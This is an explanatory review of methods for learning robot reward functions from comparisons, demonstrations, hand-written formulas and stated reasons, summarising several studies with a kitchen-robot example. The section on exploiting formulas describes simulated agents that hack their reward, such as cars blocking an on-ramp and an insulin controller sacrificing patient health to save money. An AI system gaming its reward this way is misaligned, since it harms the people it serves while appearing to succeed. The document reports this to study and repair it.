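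For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 chose the right quantities for the reward formula (speed, upright posture and height) but added them together, so a walker that stood still earned half of the maximum reward from the two posture terms. The simulator's true reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so standing still earns only about 17%. The generated formula also penalised walking faster than one metre per second, which the true reward does not. Preference comparisons therefore had to cancel an incentive to stand still before the robot could learn to walk.

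The remaining source is a set of demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, uses them to train a neural network that scores steps by how closely they resemble the demonstrations. In these tests, the demonstrations came from a software agent rather than a person. The researchers trained the agent on the true reward and recorded 50 of its attempts for each ordinary task, and as many as 500 for one task that used camera images. Such demonstrations are probably better than a novice's, and nobody could produce them this way for a task whose reward is still unknown.

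### How much the formula helped

The main comparison covered eight simulated tasks: four with a robot arm, two with walking robots and two that repeated arm tasks using camera images. Each method had ten runs, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences. All three kinds of starting reward improved on PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that Cao and colleagues built on. The language-model formulas did best on the ordinary arm tasks but led to slower learning than the hand-written one on the walking tasks. The scores average the middle half of the runs, so occasional failures would have little effect on them.

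The experiments that showed this saving still used a very large number of comparisons: 5,000 for three of the arm tasks and 10,000 for the other. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 5,000 comparisons would take a person between four and seven hours.

Neither part of the reward was enough by itself. On two robot-arm tasks, robots that learned only from a starting reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, while the full method reached 100%. With camera images, robots that learned only from the starting rewards had almost no success, because those rewards could use the object's initial position but not its current one.

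Keeping the starting reward fixed also avoids a problem with an older approach, which trains a neural reward function on demonstrations and then fine-tunes the same network on comparisons. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning got no further than a 20% success rate, while the residual version, which left the same demonstration-based reward unchanged, reached 100%. The two training stages in the older approach minimise different losses. Cao and colleagues measured the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the network, and found that it fell almost to zero as soon as the loss changed. The reward then stopped improving. They showed this on one task, and a different training recipe might avoid the problem.

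### Fewer answers and worse answers

To imitate a busy teacher, the researchers either cut the number of comparisons per session from 50 to as few as 5 or held sessions only every 20,000 steps. Over 500,000 steps, the first change reduces the total from 5,000 comparisons to 500, and the second reduces it to 1,250. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases, while the hand-written and language-model formulas kept it at 85% or more. The demonstration-based reward performed worse when sessions were small, because it gave little guidance in situations the demonstrations had not covered.

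Errors in the answers had a larger effect, as these success rates on the button task show.

| Teacher's errors | Comparisons only | With hand-written formula | With language-model formula | With demonstration-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly on close pairs | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% of answers reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% of answers reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

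The first row uses PEBBLE, while the other two use MRN with longer training, so it is not directly comparable to them. In each row, a formula helped a lot. But raising the share of reversed answers from 10% to 15% halved the success rate even with a good formula, because the correction also learns from the wrong answers.

Five volunteers also answered 400 comparisons about a robot opening a window. With a formula that measured only the distance from hand to object, the system learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The volunteers were not specialists, and the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide for hard cases, so their choices were not fully independent of the reward the system was trying to learn. Still, in one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy.

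Cao and colleagues trained policies (rules for choosing actions) in simulation, using computer-generated choices, and then ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and moving it to a target, the policy trained with a simple distance formula succeeded in 85% of trials after 600,000 training steps. PEBBLE's policy still had a 0% success rate after 800,000. On an easier pushing task, the success rates after 800,000 steps were 95% with the formula and 90% for PEBBLE. These results show that the learned behaviour transfers to a real arm, but they don't measure how many questions a person would have to answer.

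### What a bounded correction can undo

Cao and colleagues also reversed the hand-written formula, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the object and the goal. A robot trained on this formula alone could not learn the button task, but with corrections it reached 100% success. Corrections also let the robot learn a door-unlocking task despite the reversed formula, though more slowly than PEBBLE, which used no formula.

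The size of the formula's values determines how far this result extends. A correction between −1 and 1 can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2. Suppose a distance x runs from 0 to 1, the true reward is −x, and the expert has mistakenly written +x. A correction of 1 − 2x stays between −1 and 1 and makes the total 1 − x, which ranks every step correctly. If x runs from 0 to 3, the wrong formula rates the worst step 3 higher than the best, and the largest possible correction still leaves it 1 higher.

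The system rescales starting rewards to keep them in proportion to the correction, but *Residual Reward Models* describes this rescaling in two ways. In the main text, the system subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the appendix, it skips the subtraction and divides only when the standard deviation is greater than 1. According to the appendix, the hand-written distance formulas had values of about 0.01 to 1 in size, so the rescaling left them unchanged. If so, the reversed formulas were small enough that the correction could cancel them almost completely, and the reported robustness is to be expected.

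A formula with large penalties behaves differently. Suppose the cook writes −100 for every step with the blade within ten centimetres of a person, and 0 for every other step. If this happens in 1% of steps, the standard deviation is about 10, and the rescaled penalty is about −10. The rescaled penalty is smallest, at −2, when this happens in half of all steps. The correction cannot quite reach a difference of 2, so no number of comparisons can reverse the penalty on those steps. The system could only compensate by raising the reward of other steps.

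If the cook had written −1 instead of −100, the appendix's rule would have left the penalty at −1, and comparisons could have reversed it. An expert who writes a large number for emphasis turns a soft assumption into a hard one. That may be appropriate for a safety rule, but the expert should know they are doing it.

### When the robot exploits the formula

A formula that is nearly right can cause more trouble than a reversed one, which is easy to detect because the robot plainly fails. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested the residual method on four simulated problems in which a plausible formula leads to bad behaviour. In one, a fleet of autonomous cars maximises the average speed on a motorway by blocking the on-ramp so that other cars can't join. In another, a program that gives insulin to diabetes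 patients saves money at the expense of their health.

On these problems, the residual method did not learn a good correction, even from many comparisons, because the formula did not guide the robot towards enough useful behaviour. A likely reason is that both options in each comparison came from a policy trained on the current reward. If both fleets block the ramp, choosing between them does not show that leaving it open would be better.

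Their alternative, Preference-Based Reward Repair, compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy. For the insulin problem, the reference policy imitates a few expert demonstrations. The method also restricts where the correction can grow:

total loss = disagreement with the choices + λ₁ × (corrections where the formula ranked the pair correctly)² + λ₂ × (corrections to the preferred option where it ranked the pair wrongly)²

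These penalties leave the formula alone where it agrees with the person. Where it disagrees, they encourage the system to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour rather than raise the reward of the preferred one. This assumes that the formula's errors are mostly overestimates of reward. The penalties shrink over time in case that assumption is false, and the method also did well on problems where it was false.

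By the end of training, the repair method matched or beat every alternative on all four problems. It was usually well ahead after two rounds of comparisons, although on the traffic problem it only equalled a method that learned from scratch. Adding the new loss to the residual method closed the gap only on the traffic problem, so the choice of what to compare also mattered. The evidence comes from three runs per method with simulated answers, and the researchers were testing their own proposal. Longer training on the repaired insulin formula eventually made the results worse, so even the repaired formula was not fully safe to optimise.

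### Turning a demonstration into a prior

DemPref, the method that Palan and colleagues introduced, starts from a demonstration instead of a formula. It returns to the weighted sum of known features, so the task is again to find the weights w. The model of the person resembles the one for choices: the higher a trajectory's reward, the more likely the person is to demonstrate it. After n demonstrations, the prior is

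P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)]) × P(w)

where β_D is the reliability parameter for demonstrations. The system then asks for comparisons as usual, starting from this prior. In most of their experiments Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, compared with 1 for choices, because people control robots much less accurately than they judge them.

Palan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated driving, a lunar landing task and a robot arm reaching for a goal. They measured alignment between the estimated and true weights over eight repetitions. With one demonstration, the system needed 10 comparisons to reach an alignment that took 30 comparisons without it in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. A program that knew the true weights produced the demonstrations and answered the comparisons.

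These numbers are far smaller than the thousands of comparisons in the residual experiments because DemPref only had to find the weights of three or four features that the researchers had already defined, while the residual method trained a neural network on dozens of raw measurements.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the system selects questions by information gain, asking for demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the system can choose better comparisons if it already has one. In simulations, the advantage was consistent but small.

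### How weak demonstrations mislead

Three demonstrations worked better than one on the landing task. On the driving task, they worked better only during the first ten comparisons. On the reaching task, they worked worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute the reaching result to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm.

The formula shows why more evidence can make the estimate worse. In the kitchen example, one candidate counts only distance from the stove and the other counts only distance from the person. Suppose the cook cares about the person, but awkward controls keep making the arm swing too close to people. In each demonstration, the total for distance from the stove exceeds the total for distance from the person by 3. With β_D at 0.5, one demonstration gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate,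 and three such demonstrations give odds of 90 to 1.

Each correct answer to a clear comparison multiplies the odds of the right candidate by about 7.4. One answer is enough to outweigh a single bad demonstration, but outweighing three takes three answers. If the cook's errors varied between attempts, they would tend to cancel out. But awkward controls cause the same error each time, and the formula counts every repetition as new evidence. Lowering β_D reduces the harm from bad demonstrations but also the benefit of good ones.

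Another weakness of the formula is that it favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's feature totals, regardless of which other trips were possible. If the banana sits in a far corner, every trip stays far from it, but the formula still counts the large distance as evidence that the cook dislikes being near bananas. A full calculation would compare the demonstration with the other trips the cook could have chosen.

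Palan and colleagues also developed a way to improve on a poor demonstration. The system shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked option then takes the demonstration's place in the next question. A ranking of three options can carry up to 2.6 bits, more than twice as much as a choice between two. When the demonstration was poor, this method needed 10 questions to achieve what otherwise took about 20 on the landing task and far more than 25 on the driving task. The gain was smaller when the demonstration was already good.

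### What each asks of the expert

Fifteen people tried DemPref on a real robot arm, which they steered with a keyboard, and many struggled with the controls. For DemPref, the participants gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. For the alternative system, which used only inverse reinforcement learning, they gave five demonstrations. They judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred that system by a significant margin. The demonstration-only system sometimes learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that the robot did not reach for its goal.

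Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained that the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. Because it had no version that used comparisons alone, only the simulations support the claim that a person's demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed.

To write a formula, the expert must name quantities that the system can measure and say whether more of each is better, but doesn't need skill with the controls. The weights can be rough, and even an incomplete formula can be useful, as the hand-to-object distance was for opening a window. A language model can help with the code, but an expert such as a cook may still need a programmer's help. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, someone had to supply the simulator's source code, turn the model's answer into a working function and choose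 among five candidates.

A demonstration lets the expert convey knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to turn a blade smoothly. It suits tasks the expert already performs with the same controls, such as driving. Like comparisons, it cannot make up for a missing feature, such as the direction of the blade. Bıyık and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations to request.

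## What is gained by asking for reasons as well as choices?

Experts provide formulas and demonstrations before the first comparison, but they can also add information during the comparisons by giving a reason for each choice. Suppose trip A keeps the knife 2 units farther than trip B from both the stove and the person, and the cook chooses A. A reward function that counts only distance from the stove predicts this choice with a probability of 88%, and so does one that counts only distance from the person. The choice therefore leaves the odds between the two functions unchanged, as would any number of similar choices. The cook could distinguish them by adding a reason, such as "it avoids the stove".

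A system that selects questions by information gain would avoid this pair if a better one were available. But there may not be a better one when the pairs come from recordings of a robot, because features that vary together in one recording often vary together in the others.

### When the wrong feature predicts the right choices

A feature can predict a person's choices even though the person doesn't care about it. Such spurious correlations are hard to notice in a neural reward function. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program with access to the true reward made the choices.

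In one task, a robot arm had to bring its tip to a target. The learned reward function predicted 96.6% of the choices in a separate test set. But an arm trained on it folded itself up and spun, and it reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward.

In another task, a robot fed a patient with a spoon. Almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, so "farther back" predicted the choices about as well as "closer to the mouth". The learned reward function kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, and it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one in the mouth. It too predicted more than 97% of the test choices. The test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so they contained the same correlation and did not reveal the error.

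The arm did far better when Tien and colleagues removed measurements that did not affect its true reward, such as its joint angles. They knew which measurements to remove because they had written the true reward. When a task's reward is unknown, someone has to say which measurements matter.

### Asking which feature mattered most

The simplest way to get a reason is to offer a list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. Their model of the answer allows for mistakes, as the Bradley-Terry model does for choices:

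P(feature f | w) = exp(β_F w_f Δ_f) / Σᵢ exp(β_F wᵢ Δᵢ)

Here Δ_f is the size of the difference between the two trips on feature f, and β_F is the reliability parameter for feature answers. The product w_f Δ_f is the feature's contribution to the difference in reward. The larger this contribution, the more likely the person is to name the feature.

If the list contains only the two distances and β_F is 1, the answer "stove" raises the probability of the stove candidate from 50% to 88%, whereas the choice between the same two trips left it unchanged. With all six kitchen features on the list, a feature answer could add up to 2.6 bits of information to the choice, which provides at most one bit.

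The formula works as printed only if more of each feature is better. A strongly disliked feature has a large negative weight, so the formula would make it the least likely answer. Basu and colleagues avoided this by using the absolute value of each contribution when they estimated β_F from people's answers.

The experiments used simulated driving with seven features, including speed and distance from other cars. The simulated users had 20 different sets of true weights and answered up to 40 questions each. When they answered perfectly, feature questions improved four measures of accuracy, including the probability assigned to the true weights and the quality of the driving produced by the learned weights. The improvement remained when the users made realistic errors.

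The researchers ran a small pilot study with people to find out what errors were realistic. The reliability of participants' choices was about 1.6 when they only compared trips and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If the better trip leads by 0.5, people choose it 69% of the time at the lower reliability and 94% at the higher. Each choice then provides about 0.1 bits of information in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so asking people to name a feature may have also improved their choices between trips.

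People may choose more reliably when they also have to name a feature because it makes them look more carefully, and most participants believed that it helped them compare. When the system planned to ask about features, it also favoured pairs of trips that differed in only a few ways, which are easier to judge. The pilot can't separate these effects. The simulations with errors used the pilot's figures, so part of the advantage in those simulations comes from more reliable choices.

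Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. In a simulation of one set of weights, this option raised the probability assigned to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the researchers built the option into the rule for selecting questions. They had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and suspect that it interacted badly with volume removal, the selection rule they used.

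Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature questions. In ten new traffic situations, each student saw how a car would drive under each of their two learned reward functions. They chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also said that the questions helped them understand how the car worked, although it gave them no explanations. Both methods used the same number of comparisons, so the one with feature questions received up to twice as many answers. The study shows that a comparison is more useful when it comes with a reason, but not how much time the expert saves.

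### Treating silence as information

A person who names one feature has also left the others out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use both facts. Their example is a forager choosing mushrooms. After asking which mushroom is better, the system asks which has the better colour, which has the better smell, and so on. It then trains the reward function on both kinds of answer:

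loss = (1 − m) × disagreement with the choices between mushrooms + m × disagreement with the choices between features

The number m sets the balance, and 0.5 worked best. The reward must be a sum of one term per feature so that the system can score a feature such as colour separately from the others.

The forager also says which features mattered. The system infers that the others did not affect this choice and creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two mushrooms. Suppose each mushroom has two features, the first being poison content, and the forager prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first. The second feature did not matter, so the forager should also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). The system adds this pair to its data without the forager having to compare it.

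The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. Each feature can be swapped or left alone, so three of them give 2³ = 8 versions of the pair, seven of which are new.

Seven new pairs give less information than seven new answers, because they all follow from one statement. In the two-feature example, the original pair and its swapped version are both consistent with any reward in which the first weight is negative and the second is less than ten times its size, but the forager's statement implied that the second feature did not matter at all. The best fit of the Bradley-Terry model to these two pairs still gives the second feature a weight of zero, because any other weight makes one of the two choices more probable and the other less probable, and the loss from the less probable one is always larger.

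When a person's reason leaves out a feature, Peng and colleagues infer only that the feature's values in the pair at hand did not affect the choice. They also considered a broader inference, that the feature never matters to this person, which would turn each reason into a standing rule, much like a written scoring criterion. The difference is important when two options are equal on some feature. If both trips point the blade away from people, the cook has no reason to mention it. The broader inference would then teach the system that the direction of the blade is irrelevant. The narrower one does no harm, because swapping two equal values changes nothing.

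### Mushrooms, flights and effort

In the mushroom simulations, each mushroom had six features, each with three possible values. The true reward depended on one, three or all six features, and the simulated forager always knew exactly which ones. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than any alternative, and removing either the feature comparisons or the swaps made it slightly worse. Its advantage over plain comparisons was greatest when only one feature mattered, which is when a reason excludes the most, as with the sponge, the banana and the soup can.

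The flight experiment used real people's descriptions from an earlier study. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, used each description to list which of eight features were relevant. The features included price, airline and number of stops. Across 20 sets of preferences, the method again needed fewer comparisons than plain preference learning, despite the untidy language.

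For the user study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. The first group compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third did both and described the important features. Everyone answered 30 questions. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions, especially when few features mattered.

The group that compared features and described them did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the group that only compared mushrooms, and did not take significantly longer. The group that compared features without describing them did worse on all three measures. This is strange because the people who gave descriptions did everything that group did and also had to write. Chance differences between groups of 12 could explain it. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference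 is also weak evidence that descriptions add no difficulty, frustration or time.

The researchers gave participants a reward function, taught them to calculate scores from it, and asked them to answer according to it rather than their own preferences. Someone with the weights on the screen can read off which features matter, but a cook without them has to work out why one trip looked better.

### Reasons in a person's own words

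In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) asked people for the reasons for their own preferences. Participants watched pairs of videos in which a robot moved between three people to collect a star. They imagined being one of those people and chose the video they preferred. One group of 20 only chose, while another group of 20 could also explain each choice in a text box.

GPT-4 identified which of three features each explanation mentioned (distance to the goal, distance to people or speed), whether the person approved, and whether the feature's value was high or low. The system then found the part of the preferred video where the feature was highest or lowest and adjusted the reward for those moments. A reason such as "it kept its distance" identifies both a feature and a moment, so it also addresses the credit assignment problem.

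Each group supplied 400 choices. The robot trained on both choices and reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained on choices alone reached about 0.6. In simulations, where a program supplied the reasons, the method that used reasons learned faster from 200 questions than plain preference learning did from 400.

Real explanations were incomplete, and GPT-4 sometimes misread them. Participants gave a reason for only 61% of their preferences; the researchers had told them to leave the explanation box empty if they were unsure. Judged against a human's reading, GPT-4 identified the features correctly about 86% of the time, and about 12% of the time it found a feature that the participant had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues consider this more serious than missing a feature. When GPT-4 misses a feature, the system still has the participant's choice, but an invented feature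 gives it false evidence.

In a related method, people say how a movement should change, for example "move farther from the stove". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) reports that, in a study with ten users, this method's survey scores were on average 23.9% higher than those for plain comparisons.

### When a reason is too obvious to mention

Holk and colleagues infer nothing from a missing reason. Peng and colleagues assume that an unmentioned feature did not affect the choice, which is risky with experts because they may leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

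Suppose the cook gives a weight of 1 to distance from the stove and 3 to pointing the blade away from people. Trip A beats trip B by 2 on distance and by 1 on blade direction. The cook chooses A "because it stays away from the stove", and doesn't mention the blade because nobody would point a knife at someone. The system swaps the blade directions and records that the cook would still choose A, but the cook would now prefer B, by 3 points to 2.

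Suppose the stove's weight is already known, and the blade's weight is either 0 or 3. The real choice slightly favours the correct weight, 3, by 1.1 to 1. The invented pair favours 0 by 3.3 to 1, so together they give odds of 2.9 to 1 for the wrong weight. The error accumulates because the cook's habit is the same each time. After five such answers, the odds are about 200 to 1. The cook would then need to give nine correct answers in a row, on pairs that differ only in blade direction, to make the correct weight more probable again.

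A feature question limited to the most important feature has a similar weakness. Blade direction contributed more to this choice than the stove did, so the cook should name it. If the cook names the stove because blade direction seems too obvious to mention, the formula will again shift probability towards the wrong weight. But a printed list includes "blade direction", which may remind the cook that the system hasn't learned that it matters.

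Medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the critical decisions, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) attributes such omissions to experts' knowledge having become automatic. The 70% figure doesn't transfer directly to comparisons, because an expert who compares two trips can see the differences, whereas one who describes a procedure works from memory. Still, what experts omit can include what matters most.

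The inference from silence assumes that the expert is teaching and therefore mentions everything the system needs to know. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a system wrongly makes this assumption. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person walk along the pavement. If the person is teaching, the robot can infer that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. If the person is simply going somewhere, the choice of pavement is much weaker evidence that the grass is forbidden.

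They prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is never the safer mistake. Let U(person, system) be the accuracy of what the system learns, where "literal" describes a person who isn't teaching or a system that expects no teaching:

U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, expects a teacher)

The first step holds because a teacher's behaviour is at least as informative to a literal system as a literal person's behaviour. The second holds because a literal system has the correct model of a literal person, so no other system can learn more from that person. A literal system learning from a teacher therefore does at least as well as a system that is built for a teacher but learns from a literal person.

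The researchers also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew that a learner would watch them. The system that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal system did with people who were. It did no better than the literal system even with people who were trying to teach, partly because only 70% of them behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the literal model. These demonstrations were movements rather than stated reasons, but the same question of whether someone is trying to teach arises about a cook who doesn't mention the blade.

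A system can reduce the risk by treating swapped pairs as less reliable evidence than real answers. It can also ask directly whether an unmentioned feature mattered. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask people which features were irrelevant, since there may be many. But the system would need to ask only about features that differ between the two options and whose weights are still uncertain.

### Splitting a behaviour into the reason and the remainder

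All of these methods need a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which does not. A neural network converts each trajectory into a vector e, and a language model converts the task description into a vector t and the stated reason into a vector g. Only the neural network is trained, while the language model stays fixed. The reward is the dot product e · t.

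ReCouPLe splits e into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

aligned part = ((e · g) / (g · g)) g
remainder = e − aligned part

Multiplying each part by t splits the reward into an amount that the reason explains and an amount that it doesn't.

Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every training example the larger cube is red and the smaller one is blue. The reason given is "the cube is larger". Let g be (1, 0) and t be (1, 1). The network represents picking up the large red cube as (3, 4) and picking up the small blue one as (1, 0). Their rewards are 7 and 1, so the system makes the right choice. But size accounts for only 2 points of this 6-point lead, and colour accounts for the other 4. If the colours are swapped, the network represents picking up the large blue cube as (3, 0) and picking up the small red one as (1, 4). Their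 rewards are 3 and 5, so the robot picks up the wrong cube.

The training loss has three terms:

total loss = reason loss + λ₁ × consistency loss + λ₂ × ratio loss

The reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated from the aligned parts alone, so the reason by itself has to predict the choice. The consistency loss has two versions. The strict version is the squared difference between the two remainders, (4 − 0)² = 16 in the example, which pushes the network to make them equal. The lenient version only encourages the aligned part to favour the chosen option by more than the remainder does, and adds the ordinary loss for the total reward. The ratio loss stops the aligned part from making up the whole reward. If training removes the 4 points for colour, the large cube gets the higher reward, 3 to 1, whatever its colour.

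These losses don't tie the word "larger" to size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could use the reason's direction to represent redness and still satisfy every term. The reason helps because it is also given in tasks where the correlation is different. In the main experiment, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so redness could not explain the same reason in all of them. A system given only choices was trained on the same tasks, but it could learn to prefer red in one and blue in another.

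### When size and colour coincide

Hwang and colleagues trained each method on two tasks at a time, with 1,000 comparisons per task when the input was measurements of the cubes and 500 when it was camera images. They then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward favoured the correct behaviour. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training data | Picking up, measurements | Placing, measurements | Picking up, images | Pushing, images |
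|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Choices and reasons, method adapted from Peng and colleagues | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe, lenient | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% means the reward was higher for the wrong cube five times out of six, so it had mostly learned colour. The adapted method had the same reasons as ReCouPLe but gained much less from them. However, it had no list of features to work with, so this did not test the original method. With four tasks instead of two, both versions of ReCouPLe reached at least 96% on every image task. The results on measurements were more mixed, and choices alone did slightly better on the pulling task.

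More choices did not make up for missing reasons on picking up. Accuracy was 69.3% with 2,000 comparisons per task and no reasons, while strict ReCouPLe reached 73.3% with 200 comparisons and a reason for each. On placing, the two did about equally well.

Strict ReCouPLe also worked when most of the reasons were missing. On picking up, it reached 78.3% with reasons for 25% of the pairs, 76.7% with reasons for 50%, and 82.0% with reasons for all of them. On placing, all three figures were between 94% and 95%. These differences are small given that each figure is an average of three runs, which suggests that an expert could explain one choice in four and keep most of the benefit.

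Removing the consistency loss lowered the average accuracy on exchanged colours from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the accuracy with choices alone. Most of the gain therefore comes from assuming that anything not mentioned in the reason did not decide the choice. This was true by design for the cubes, since the larger cube was always the right one and every reason was "the cube is larger".

Another experiment more closely resembled the case where people leave some reasons unstated. In two puck-pushing tasks, several factors could affect each choice, and the background colour was the misleading feature. For each comparison, a program gave only one reason and was more likely to pick the factors that had contributed most, much as in the formula for feature answers. After the researchers swapped the background colours, the lenient version was 79.3% and 90.0% accurate on the two tasks, the strict version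 71.3% and 76.0%, and a system trained only on choices 36.7% and 22.7%. When reasons are incomplete, assuming that the stated reason mattered more than everything else therefore seems to work better than assuming that nothing else mattered.

Programs supplied all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reasons are easy to obtain and reliable. The gaps in the simulated reasons are also easier to learn from than real ones, because the program left out a given factor on some comparisons and mentioned it on others, whereas a cook who finds blade direction too obvious to mention will leave it out every time. People don't skip whole reasons at random either. In the study by Holk and colleagues, they left the box empty when they weren't sure why they preferred a video, and a reason may have helped the system most on those choices.

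## How can the system use what the expert has already taught to choose its next question?

A cook won't volunteer advice about blade direction if it seems too obvious to mention. The system could ask about it, but it would first have to work out what the cook's earlier teaching left out.

### Why advice given in advance leaves gaps

Experts know the task but not what the system has already learned. *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) points out that experts who must give all their advice in advance may state broad trends that the demonstrations already make clear. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Odom and colleagues, 2018) describes the same tendency in people who advise planning software. A longer version of that paper adds that the planner may never reach the situations the advice covers. For example, a cook might explain how to pass under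 the rack when every route the robot considers goes around it.

Odom and Natarajan instead have the system request advice on which actions to prefer and which to avoid in a group of similar situations. A system learning to drive could ask what to do at yellow lights in general. The expert might recommend braking and advise against accelerating, but leave steering open because the driver may be about to turn right.

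The system chooses its questions as follows:

1. It groups situations in which the demonstrator acted similarly.
2. It calculates an uncertainty for each situation s, U(s) = v F(s) + (1 − v) G(s). F is the entropy of the actions the demonstrator took there, G is the entropy of the actions the learned policy would take, and v sets the balance between them.
3. It averages U over each group and asks about the group with the highest average.
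4. It relearns the reward function so that the preferred actions are worth more than the avoided ones, and repeats the process until it has used up its allowance of questions.

Suppose v is 0.5. Near the stove, the cook steered left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, so F is 1 bit. The learned policy goes left 90% of the time, so G is 0.47 bits and U is 0.73. Over the open worktop, both the cook and the policy go straight 95% of the time and turn left otherwise, so U is 0.29. The system therefore asks about the area near the stove.

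Odom and Natarajan tested this on a grid with obstacles, a sailing task and a pair of traffic-light junctions. The system learned better behaviour from fewer questions than when it asked about single situations or random ones. In a drone-flying task with unreliable demonstrations, advice also worked better than demonstrations alone. However, the simulated expert was always correct, and the comparison counted only the number of questions, although advising on a group of situations takes more thought than advising on one. On the traffic task, only about 70% of situations had the same best action as the largest part of their group, so a single piece of advice could not suit every situation in a group.

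Das and colleagues worked with a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. At each step it may have several methods to choose from. In the longer version, each method's score is

score = 1/(plan length so far) + 1/(goals still unmet) + (expert rules in favour − expert rules against)

where the planner estimates the plan length and unmet goals by simulating a few steps ahead. It converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(score), and asks the expert for a rule when the entropy of those probabilities is too high. The threshold in the experiments was 0.5.

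Suppose the planner has to clear a block and three methods score equally. Each has a probability of one third, which gives an entropy of 1.1 using natural logarithms, so the planner asks the expert. The expert replies that, if there is space on the table, moving the block there is better than stacking it on block E. The probabilities become 67% for the table, 9% for stacking on E and 24% for the remaining method. The rule also applies whenever the same choice comes up again. The rule is a soft assumption, because the planner can still go back and try another method if the preferred one fails.

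On 12 sets of planning problems with a ten-minute limit, this planner solved a larger share than planners that received advice in advance, asked for it at random or had none. It also produced the shortest plans on average for the problems that all of them solved. The comparison with advance advice suggests that an expert's rules are more useful when the system requests them. The planner uses the rules without checking whether they are right.

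Both selection rules are based on uncertainty, so they can miss a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time. If awkward controls always swing the arm too close to people, the demonstrations will be consistent and the learned policy will probably have low entropy. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses prediction errors instead, in a system that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The system asks about at least one situation from every group, then asks more in groups where the feedback contradicted its predictions. It also chooses between forms of feedback, such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations, according to how informative each has been and how much effort it takes. The tests were simulated and assumed that all feedback was accurate.

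### Telling neglect from indifference

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks at features rather than situations, because knowing where the robot is unsure does not reveal which weight in its reward function is wrong. For example, a cook who is concentrating on the stove will keep a similar distance from it in every demonstration. If the cook's distance from people varies widely, the cook may not care about it, or may have been too busy with the stove to control it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

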